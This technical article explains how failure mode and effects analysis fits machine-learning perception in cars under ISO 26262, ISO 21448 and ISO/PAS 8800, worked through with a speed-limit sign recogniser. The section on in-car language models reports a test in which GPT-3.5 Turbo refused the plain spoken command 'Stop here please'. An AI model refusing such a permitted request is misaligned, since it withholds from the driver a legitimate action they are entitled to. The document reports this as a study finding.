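# FMEA for machine-learning perception under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

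## FMEA under ISO 26262 and what neural networks change

Before a product goes on sale, a team of engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find out how it might fail. They list the ways a part or process can go wrong, trace each failure to its causes and effects, and decide which to act on first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the concept to 1949 and says it was first described in a United States military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

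Carmakers use FMEA alongside ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Both suit systems whose correct behaviour engineers have specified. However, engineers train a neural network that recognises road signs on labelled images instead of programming it, and it can misread a sign even when the camera, processor and code all work as designed.

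In speed-limit sign recognition, for example, a camera films the road, a network reads the signs, and the adaptive cruise control, which holds the car's speed and its distance from the traffic ahead, uses the limit as its target speed. A corroded plug can cut off the images, but the system can also cause harm when nothing is broken, if the network reads 50 as 80.

### The seven steps and one ordinary row

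Until 2019, a supplier with customers on both sides of the Atlantic had to work from two FMEA manuals with different rating tables, one from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and one from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA). *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper from the VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), says the manuals were merged because having two caused confusion and added complexity. The joint handbook, published in June 2019, sets out seven steps.

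In planning and preparation, the first step, the team sets the boundaries of the analysis and picks an earlier FMEA to start from, if the company has one. In the structure analysis, it breaks the system down into elements, in this case the driver assistance system, the camera module within it and the connector on the module. In the function analysis, it assigns each element its functions and their requirements. The camera module, for example, has to send images to the processor at a fixed rate. In the failure analysis, the team works out how each function could fail and links the failures into a chain. The failure mode belongs to the element in focus, its cause lies one level below and its effect one level above, so the same event can be a cause in one row and an effect in another.

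Risk analysis, the fifth step, records the measures already in place and rates the failure on three scales from 1 to 10: severity (S) for the effect, occurrence (O) for the likelihood of the cause, and detection (D) for the chance that the failure slips through, with 10 the worst. Optimization adds new measures, with a responsible person and a deadline for each, and the team then rates occurrence and detection again. The seventh step is documentation, including a report of the results. With invented ratings, the row for the corroded connector might look like this:

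| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera module sends images to the processor | Image stream stops | Corroded connector pin | Cruise control keeps an outdated, higher limit | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The team rates occurrence at 2 because sealed connectors of a proven design rarely corrode, and detection at 5 because salt-spray tests would probably, but not certainly, expose a bad seal before production.

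Teams traditionally multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000, and worked down from the top. Here it is 8 × 2 × 5 = 80. The trouble is that multiplication gives the three ratings equal weight, so a failure that could kill someone may rank level with a nuisance that is hard to detect. The 2019 handbook therefore replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a change that AIAG (2019) announced together with revised rating tables. Action Priority is a lookup table that puts most weight on severity, then on occurrence, and least on detection. Three rows with the same RPN come out differently in the matrix that Barsalou prints:

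| S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 | Medium |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 | Low |

For a High priority, the team must add a measure or document why the existing ones suffice. For Medium it should do one or the other, and for Low it may do neither. The connector is a Medium. To compare the two systems, Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. With an RPN threshold of 100, 5,141 of them required action, while only 3,199 were High. However, 249 of the High combinations had an RPN below 100, so the threshold would have missed them. The disagreement comes from the arithmetic, but the proportions will not carry over to a real FMEA, where ratings are not random.

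### ASILs, and two directions of analysis

ISO 26262 has a separate scale for how strictly engineers must develop a function. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, they consider the function in particular driving situations and classify each hazardous event by severity (S0 to S3, from no injuries to life-threatening ones), exposure (E0 to E4, how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (C0 to C3, how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm). Together, the three classes determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. For classes above zero, adding the three digits gives the same result, with 10 corresponding to ASIL D, 9 to C, 8 to B and 7 to A. Any lower sum corresponds to QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

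Suppose the cruise control accelerates towards 120 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Engineers might judge this S3, E4 and, because the driver can simply brake, C1 (these classes are again invented). The sum would be 8 and the level ASIL B. The ASIL does not depend on how likely the failure is. Exposure rates how often the road situation arises, unlike occurrence in an FMEA, which rates how likely the cause of a failure is. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that the ASIL passes from the hazard to a safety goal and then to every safety requirement that engineers derive from that goal. The ASIL determines which test methods and documents those requirements need.

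Engineers use FMEA once there is a design to analyse. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), citing Part 9 of ISO 26262, distinguishes inductive methods, which go from possible causes to their effects, from deductive ones, which start from a failure and look for its causes. FMEA is inductive. The usual deductive method is fault tree analysis, in which engineers put an undesired event at the top, such as "cruise control receives too high a limit", and break it down into causes using AND and OR gates. The corroded connector would appear near the bottom of such a tree. If the car also checks each limit against a digital map, an AND gate joins the camera's failure to the map's. Fault trees can therefore show failures that need several events at once, which are hard to analyse with FMEA.

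In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) place safety analyses at two points in the standard's sequence of documents, after the system architecture and after the software architecture. Their example is a lane detector with two networks, each meant to compensate for the other's failures. In the analysis, both networks turn out to have a similar architecture and the same training data, so they are liable to fail on the same images.

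### What a row takes for granted

The connector's row was easy to fill in because four conditions held: its function was specified, the system could be divided into parts with their own functions, the team could list the failure modes in advance, and it could estimate at least roughly how likely they were. All four conditions are in doubt for a trained network, though to different degrees.

A failure mode is a departure from what a function requires, so identifying one requires a specification. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, point out that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification which engineers refine and verify step by step. A training set cannot replace this specification because it is a finite set of examples and gives no rule for other images. A complete rule for recognizing pedestrians may not exist. Speed-limit signs are easier because the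 law fixes their design, but it does not define which arrays of pixels count as a 50 in rain, at an angle or behind a branch.

Engineers can write a partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define it as a precondition and a postcondition on a function F. For every input I that satisfies the precondition, the pair (I, F(I)) must satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may allow several. For example, "The output is a limit that exists in this country" is partial. It rules out 57 but does not catch a reading of 80 when the sign shows 50. An invariance is stronger. It requires the reading to stay the same after some change g to the image, such as adding snow, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). Somebody still has to decide how much snow may cover the digits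 before the right answer changes.

Structure analysis needs parts with separable functions. The perception component, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, meets this requirement as a whole. The sign recogniser, for example, takes in images and outputs a speed limit. The network inside is harder to break down because no designer assigned its layers and connections tasks such as "find the rim" or "read the first digit". Salay and colleagues accept that it may be possible to extract units with distinct functions from a trained model. They object that this structure emerges in training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain on a slightly different dataset, so an FMEA of the network's inside would lose its validity with every update.

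The same paper concludes that failure analysis is no different for a machine-learning component, so the existing recommendations of ISO 26262 apply. It argues that any fault in a network can only raise the error rate, and so leads to one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most programmed software fails in that way too. This is correct, but "incorrect output" is too coarse for an FMEA. Reading a speed limit of 50 as 80 has a different effect on the road from reading 80 as 50, and a team can list the two errors separately, just as it can separate a late reading from a missing one. The circumstances that cause the errors are harder to list in full. Radlak and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,470 individual hazards for computer vision algorithms, and a list that long gives little reason to think that the next one will be complete.

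Likelihood is the most awkward of the four. A network has a measured error rate, which ordinary software does not, but that rate holds only for the test images. Salay and colleagues warn that the estimate has only a statistical guarantee, that the rate in operation may differ from it, and that rare, safety-critical cases tend to be under-represented in the data. An occurrence rating for "reads 50 as 80" would have to average over conditions such as clean signs at noon and dirty signs at dusk, and nobody knows their exact proportions. Treating the network as software makes the problem harder. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a hardware component may have a very low but non-zero error rate, because engineers cannot eliminate random failures, whereas they can eliminate every software error on a known input. Under the standard's unit-testing requirement, each failure on the test set is therefore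 serious at every ASIL, so the developers of a recogniser that reads 9,950 of 10,000 test signs correctly would have to account for fifty known errors.

### The two Waterloo analyses

Both of these studies came from the University of Waterloo in Canada and examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, so they belong to the history of the subject. They remain the most systematic account of where the standard and machine learning collide. The 2017 paper found five areas of conflict and made a recommendation on each:

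- **Hazards.** A driver who trusts the automation too much can come to harm without any malfunction, so the definition of a hazard should cover such interactions.
- **Faults.** Errors in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's topology call for detection tools of their own.
- **Training sets.** Where nobody can specify a function completely, the standard should accept partial specifications and demand requirements and coverage measures for the data.
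- **Extent of use.** Developers should confine machine learning to individual components and avoid "end-to-end" systems that go straight from sensor data to steering.
- **Software techniques.** The standard should state what a technique is for, and leave open how developers achieve it.

The last point rests on a count of the techniques in Part 6 of the standard, which covers software. Part 6 lists 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units of code. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 by whether they work on a trained model unchanged, work after adaptation, or do not apply. Boundary-value analysis works unchanged, and so does fault injection, which can be done by breaking links in the network or altering its weights at random. A code walk-through needs adapting. The rule against using a variable name twice does not apply, because it has no counterpart in a neural network. About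 40% of the 34 techniques do not apply. Radlak and colleagues present the result more favourably, reporting that 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques can be used directly or after adaptation, but they add that Salay and colleagues did not cover how effective these techniques are against the newly identified failure modes. The highly recommended techniques that work unchanged also belong mostly to the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

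In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 requirement by requirement, now counting 83 methods, and identified two obstacles to applying them to neural networks: the missing specification and a model that people cannot interpret. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it. For each obstacle, they then calculated the share of the total weight belonging to methods that remain usable, averaged over the four ASILs.

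| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

A perception network usually faces both obstacles, but the report's scores do not cover that combination. A method would have to work despite both, so no more than 26% of verification and 52% of testing could remain. The scores measure applicability and weight, not how many errors a method finds, so they cannot be converted into a level of safety. The report's first remedy is that developers must not use machine learning for a safety requirement that ordinary programming can meet. For other requirements, they should write the strongest partial specification they can, specify the data set, prefer the most interpretable model that does the job, and check whether the network passed or failed each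 test for the right reason. Where the error rate stays too high, the surrounding architecture has to compensate, for instance with diverse networks that vote.

### Hardware faults still fit

None of this changes how FMEA applies to hardware such as the connector. The sign recogniser's camera, cables, memory and processor all have specified functions and known failure modes. Salay and colleagues note that even a weight that changes at random while the network is running is a conventional fault in the underlying platform.

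For such faults ISO 26262 also has a quantitative method related to FMEA, called failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). Engineers divide each component's failure rate among its failure modes and calculate how much of it the built-in diagnostics detect. If the connector fails at a rate λ and a check for missing images detects a share c of those failures, the rate of undetected failures is λ(1 − c). With an invented rate of 20 failures per billion hours and 99% coverage, that is 0.2 failures per billion hours. Such calculations are used to produce three metrics. The single-point fault metric expresses how well the design guards against single faults that would directly violate a safety goal. The latent fault metric does the same for faults that go unnoticed until a second one occurs, and the third is an overall probabilistic metric for hardware failures. Misreadings cannot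 be included in these calculations because they depend on which signs the car passes and do not occur at a steady rate per hour of operation. VDA calls FMEDA's potential for purely software-related scopes "very limited" and notes that software has no standardised failure probabilities.

The 2019 handbook also added a supplement, FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), for failures that occur during customer use. *J1739* (2021), the FMEA standard from the American engineering society SAE International, has since adopted both FMEA-MSR and Action Priority. The team rates how often the failure occurs in use and how well the car monitors for it, and considers whether a reaction such as a warning or a fallback mode makes the effect less severe. The connector failure rates well because the processor detects that the images have stopped, warns the driver and stops using the sign-based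 target speed. A wrong speed-limit reading of 80 arrives on time and in the proper format, so the car can only detect it by comparing it with another source, such as the map.

### The VDA's verdict of 2025

In November 2025 the VDA published an assessment of FMEA for software as a non-binding recommendation to its members. The volume covers fifteen risk analysis methods, and the software in its scope includes AI models. According to the volume, the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations for software-induced risks, and companies' existing risk analyses often take too much time and labour and achieve too little.

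VDA nevertheless sees benefits in applying FMEA to software. The analysis covers functions and logic rather than lines of code, and it can reveal faulty state transitions, incomplete requirements or poorly defined interfaces early in development. It also structures the work of preventing, detecting and mitigating failures, and helps the team better understand the critical connections in the architecture. For the sign recogniser, the team would ask, for example, what the cruise control does if a speed limit arrives late or not at all.

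FMEA's limits matter more for a neural network. FMEA does not guarantee completeness, because it covers only the systems, processes and functions that the team knows at the time. It misses risks from "undetected, unspecified or unmodelled states", and VDA considers this especially significant in software, where complex state transitions and emergent behaviour can occur. FMEA-MSR also misses operating states that nobody has identified. A team may complete its table, with a measure for every entry, and still have no row for the network reading a faded 50 speed-limit sign as an 80 when the sun is low. VDA advises combining methods, and it separately lists the analysis in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault.

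## Unsafe behaviour without a fault: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

When a network misreads a faded 50 speed-limit sign as an 80 in low sun, engineers may find no fault to repair. ISO 21448 covers such errors under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

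### A dead camera, a coding error and a misread sign

Suppose three cars pass the sign at the start of a 50 km/h zone, and all three keep going at 80 km/h. In the first car, the camera has just failed, so the cruise control still has the old limit. In the second, the network reads the sign correctly, but a coding error makes the software pass on the previous value. In the third, the camera, code and processor all work as designed, but the sun is low, the sign is faded and the network outputs 80.

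The dead camera is a random hardware fault and the coding error is a systematic fault, and ISO 26262 covers both. The misreading comes from a functional insufficiency, which ISO divides into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain circumstances activate it. For example, the system cannot process an uncommon road sign that the developers left out of the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's short range, that contributes in the same way. Both kinds also include weaknesses that keep the car from preventing or catching foreseeable misuse by the driver.

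The low-sun misreading is a performance insufficiency once someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Until then, ISO calls it a potential performance insufficiency. A network that confuses two kinds of parking sign also has a weakness, but that weakness is not a functional insufficiency of the cruise control if the cruise control never uses parking signs.

The line between a fault and an insufficiency is partly a convention. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, and a training set without low-sun images does look like a mistake. ISO separates the two because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. A programmer can correct the coding error and confirm the fix with a test, but the misreading has no faulty line of code to correct. The remedy may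 be to change the function itself, for instance so that the car never raises its speed on a camera reading alone.

### From low sun to harm

ISO 21448 includes a cause-and-effect model for such cases. Here it is with the misread sign filled in:

| Link in the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Low sun on a faded 50 sign |
| Functional insufficiency of an element | The network separates 5 from 8 poorly at low contrast |
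| Output insufficiency | The recogniser reports 80 instead of 50 |
| Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle | The car holds 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone |
| Hazardous event | A pedestrian steps into the road ahead |
| Harm | The driver brakes too late and the car hits the pedestrian |

A triggering condition is a specific condition of the driving scenario that sets off the system's reaction. Neither the sun nor the network's weakness causes harm alone. The effect of the wrong output depends on the architecture. If the cruise control adopts every camera reading, the network's weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls the weakness a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car accepts a speed limit only when it matches the digital map, the map must be wrong at the same moment for the hazardous behaviour to occur, and the weakness is a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

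The pedestrian and the slow driver contribute to the harm, but ISO does not treat them as its source. A driver looking at a phone commits indirect misuse, which makes the hazardous behaviour harder to control but cannot cause the misreading. Direct misuse, however, can be a triggering condition. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Harm may also need several conditions to coincide. In another ISO example, one triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path while another keeps the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive.

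Most of this chain fits into an FMEA row. The wrong limit is the failure mode, the network's weakness is the cause, and the excessive speed is the effect. The low sun has no column because it is neither a part of the car nor the failure of a part. A team can write it into the cause column, but then each weakness needs a separate row for each of its triggers.

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 lists remedies including system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority. For the sign recogniser, these could mean a camera with better contrast, a rule to ignore readings when the sun is directly ahead, or a request that the driver confirm any higher limit.

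### Scenarios that nobody has listed

A team can only break chains it knows about. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know them and whether they can cause hazardous behaviour. The examples below are invented. The bottom row holds unknown scenarios, which become known once somebody thinks of them.

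| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: clean sign at noon | Area 2: faded sign in low sun |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: mossy sign that the network happens to read correctly | Area 3: sticker on a lorry showing the lorry's own maximum speed |

The aim is to evaluate and reduce the risk in both hazardous areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the process with reference to the standard's 2019 predecessor. Hazard identification moves a scenario from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, and mitigation then makes it safe. For example, once a test driver has seen the cruise control act on a lorry's sticker, the team can collect pictures of such stickers, retrain the network and test it again.

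FMEA helps mainly with the known scenarios because each row must name a failure. It can also help with unknown scenarios, since a team can write down "reads 50 as 80" without knowing what would cause it. A check against the map can then catch the error whether the trigger is low sun or a sticker. However, the table does not show how many triggers are missing.

ISO 21448 therefore has separate clauses for evaluating known scenarios and for evaluating the residual risk from unknown ones. Developers set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, and a validation target that would show they have met it, such as an endurance run without hazardous behaviour. If hazardous behaviour occurs at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million kilometres, a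 team has to drive about 3 million kilometres without seeing any hazardous behaviour. The team also has to drive on roads and in weather similar to those that customers will meet.

Another approach is to let the car detect unfamiliar images while driving. Henriksson and colleagues tested three such "supervisors" on four networks trained to classify small everyday photographs. When they set the threshold to reject 95% of the images from one unfamiliar collection, the supervisors also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar images, depending on the network and the method. The rates for road signs with current networks will differ, but engineers must still balance missing unfamiliar images against rejecting familiar ones. A supervisor also does not catch familiar-looking signs that the network misclassifies.

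### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope, but it is not mainly about AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, focuses on AI. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends the clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also applies to systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

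Developers therefore have to decide which document governs which part. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained models in it, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and any component that is not an AI model. In the sign recogniser, code that resizes the images would fall under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system. The paper's example is a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. It has no complex sensors, so Skoglund and colleagues needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, whereas the sign recogniser also needs ISO 21448.

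ISO/PAS 8800 also has its own causal model, which is for finding the cause of a weakness such as a network's poor reading of low-contrast digits. The chain in ISO 21448 can start with that weakness. According to the contents list, the ISO/PAS 8800 model consists of a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. ISO uses it to derive safety requirements for the AI system and measures to reduce the risk.

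Hawkins (2025) illustrates such requirements with a network that detects stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, an example for the British Standards Institution (BSI). The vehicle-level analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and the AI team takes this figure as given. Allowing for braking distance and for the many frames in which each sign appears, the engineers require correct detection in 95% of the frames with a stop sign within 80 metres. They then translate this and two other requirements into a test metric, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The chosen model stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If a network meets its requirements for only part of its possible inputs, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system.

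ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis, which remain vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. An analyst therefore cannot use ISO/PAS 8800 alone to determine whether a wrong speed limit could kill someone. The document also sets no detailed requirements for the process or product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. ISO considers such requirements impossible to set because AI has so many applications with different safety requirements, and because the state of the art changes so quickly.

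Instead, each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case linking safety claims to evidence. The document still has binding requirements, such as the duty to carry out a safety analysis, but developers should not expect it to give a permitted rate of misread signs. This makes it usable for many kinds of AI but leaves the hardest judgement to the carmaker and its assessors.

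### Safety analysis under Clause 13

The design requirements that Hawkins restates include a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. This wording suits a neural network because its wrong outputs are easier to list than its parts.

Clause 13 covers safety analysis, including analysis based on test results (section 13.4.2). Skoglund and colleagues describe three activities that follow a failed test: evaluating the risk, finding the root cause and mitigating it. Suppose the recogniser reads 50 as 80 on twelve test images, and eleven of them show a sign with the sun behind it. The team would estimate what this error could do on the road, check whether the training data contained enough backlit signs, and then change the dataset, the model, the requirements or the development process. An FMEA usually starts with a failure that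 somebody has imagined, but this analysis starts with one found in testing, so it can include errors that nobody on the team would have suggested.

Section 13.4.3 has the title "Safety analysis techniques". Ansys, a maker of engineering software, lists six techniques for Clause 13 as a whole and notes that the list is not exhaustive. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, recommend the same six:

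- **FMEA** and **fault tree analysis**, which engineers already use under ISO 26262.
- **Event tree analysis**, which starts with an event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails.
- **Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP)**, in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to each function.
- **Bayesian networks**, which express how the probability of one event depends on others.
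- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, which looks for unsafe control actions.

Clause 13 therefore includes FMEA but gives it no special status. According to Ansys, developers can apply the techniques or adapt them. Skoglund and colleagues likewise write that teams may reuse or enhance FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, but note that these techniques make certain assumptions about the system.

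Two annexes are relevant to the same question. Both are informative, meaning that they offer guidance but set no requirements. Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the ISO draft of August 2024, it covers Part 4, on system-level development, and Part 6, on software. Six years earlier, Salay and Czarnecki had examined Part 6 in a similar way, and an official document now addresses the problem they described. Annex E contains a worked example of STPA.

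### STPA compared with FMEA

Nancy Leveson developed STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The example in Annex E follows STPA's four steps and then adds safety measures. For the speed-limit function, the analysis would go roughly as follows.

The team first defines the purpose and scope, including the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury in a collision. It then draws the control structure, in which the driver sets the cruise control, the cruise control commands the engine and brakes, and the sensors provide feedback. Next it looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, such as "cruise control raises the speed to 80 in a 50 zone". An action can also be unsafe because it is missing, comes at the wrong time or lasts too long. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could occur.

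A misread sign is one such scenario. In another, the network correctly reads an 80 sign that applies only to the exit lane. In a third, the driver has switched the sign function off, or thinks they have, and is surprised when the car speeds up. No component has failed in the last two, so an FMEA that examines components one at a time can easily miss them. STPA avoids this by starting from a loss and working down to the combinations of actions and circumstances that could cause it.

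STPA does not produce a ranking like Action Priority, so a team with two hundred causal scenarios needs another way to decide where to begin. It also relies on people to think of conditions such as low sun or an exit lane. FMEA is better suited to going through every possible wrong output of the recogniser and recording a measure and a responsible person for each. A team can therefore use STPA to identify which wrong outputs matter and in what context, and FMEA to track what it does about them.

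### A QM component with a SOTIF hazard

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argued in February 2026 that developers wrongly assume a component classed as QM, below ASIL A, needs no SOTIF analysis. Their example is a Level 2+ driver assistance system that allows hands-off driving on certain roads while the driver remains responsible. An AI-based perception module has to recognise whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the engineers designed the function.

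The hazard arises on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to one. The module places the car on the motorway, the system offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed this wrong activation under both standards:

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | Sideways collision with other vehicles | Wrong path takes the car out of its lane and into a vehicle or object |
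| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | No rating |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM | Assessment of residual risk required |

The severity and controllability are identical. Under ISO 26262, the low exposure reduces the sum to 6, one short of ASIL A. In the SOTIF analysis, severity and controllability above zero are enough to require a closer look. The same could happen with the speed-limit function. With S3 and C1, it would be QM if the dangerous situation were rare enough for E2, but a wrong limit could still kill someone.

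From this row, the paper derives the requirement that the driving system "shall use diverse sensing procedures" to make sure the car is inside the ODD. It then breaks this into nine more specific requirements, including that the module must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar. If confidence that the car is inside the ODD falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with an alert to the driver and a controlled deceleration.

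The case study shows that a QM class does not remove the need to assess SOTIF. It does not show how dangerous the module is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the example that the residual risk is too high. One requirement calls for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies five times a second, the minimum rate for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in that time. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, so a team that tested only the percentage could pass a module that far exceeds the ten-hour limit.

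### Language models in the car

ISO/PAS 8800 applies beyond perception, and carmakers may also use it when a language model carries out spoken commands. In June 2026, Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover concluded in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for this purpose. They built a safety argument around two causes of delayed steering. One was slow responses, and the other was behaviour that does not match what the driver or the designers intended. Several branches of the argument lacked adequate evidence.

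They tested an open-source system that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and runs the driving command that the model selects. They gave four models 30 commands each. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command, and its slowest response took 4.6 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a lane change to the left.

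Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that thirty commands can show that such failures happen but not how often. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the refusal came from the oldest, so the particular errors may already be out of date. Carmakers' limited access to the models is a more lasting problem. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on managing datasets, but a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training data and knows little about how the developer trained it. The carmaker can test the model in the car and add a monitor around it, though Feakins and colleagues found it unclear how such a monitor would work.

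### Status of the standards in 2026

ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from June 2022. The identical British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has the status "Current, Under Review". Both ISO 21448 and the draft of Annex C refer to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, so a new edition of ISO 26262 would call for a new gap analysis.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the least settled of the three. The ISO catalogue lists it as "to be revised", a stage it reached on 10 February 2026. ISO withdraws a publicly available specification that does not become a full standard within six years, so the deadline for this one is December 2030. A proposed second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was to contain general requirements, but ISO has listed it as abandoned since March 2026. Work on examples is going ahead. The German standards body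 DIN lists 2 June 2026 as the start date for a technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

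## Failure modes of perception outputs and their effects on driving

An FMEA team can treat a neural network as a black box, because the network's outputs are easier to list than its parts. For a sign recogniser, the team specifies what the network should output and lists the ways the output can be wrong, late or missing.

### Seven failure modes and an eighth

The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail. In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) checked whether the list also suits systems with embedded AI, and added an eighth. Their case study is adaptive cruise control with sign recognition. The recogniser reports the speed limit and the distance to the point where it starts to apply. The distance is continuous, but the limit is a category, so a reading of the limit either matches the sign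 or does not. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure mode | Speed limit | Distance to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No function | No limit reported | No distance reported |
| Partial function | Wrong limit | Distance too short |
| Degraded function | Does not apply | Error grows as the camera mount loosens |
| Intermittent function | Limit drops out in some frames | Distance drops out in some frames |
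| Unintended function | Limit reported without a sign | Distance to a sign that does not exist |
| Exceeding function | Does not apply | Distance too long |
| Delayed function | Limit arrives after the car has passed the sign | Distance arrives too late to use |
| Early function (new) | Car receives the next zone's limit too soon | Distance arrives before the car can use it |

Degraded and excessive function do not apply to categories because either would be an incorrect category, which Campean and colleagues count as partial function. They added early function because one team might otherwise classify a premature output as unintended and another, if the value is continuous, as intermittent. Listing it separately also helps engineers remember that an output can come too early.

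Late outputs are harder to classify. A short delay that the system can compensate for may count as intermittent function, and a long one as no function. An older taxonomy of computer failures grades delays by their consequences. Campean and colleagues object that engineers would then judge the failure mode and its effect together, which could bias their view of the effect. They instead want the timing requirement to state both the target and the grades of delay.

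Campean and colleagues did the case study on paper, without assuming a particular design or running images through a recogniser, and stopped before analysing effects or assigning ratings. They showed that the list can describe a recogniser's errors, but not that it helps teams find more errors.

The categories are also too broad to serve as FMEA rows. Reading a 30 sign as 80 and reading an 80 sign as 30 both count as partial function. A country with ten speed limits has 10 × 9 = 90 possible confusions, so a team would have to group them, for instance by the direction and size of the speed difference.

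Guide words can also generate the list. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapt HAZOP to perception because they consider the established methods poorly suited to machine learning and its sensors. For example, the guide words "omission", "commission" and "incorrect" would lead a team to consider a missed sign, a falsely detected one and a misread one. The method is used to find the causes of known hazards, so the vehicle-level hazards must already have been identified.

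### Equal in accuracy, unequal in risk

With invented ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, two of the ninety confusions might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 read as 80 | Car accelerates towards 80 km/h in a 30 zone | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 | High |
| 80 read as 30 | Car brakes hard and the car behind may hit it | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 | Medium |

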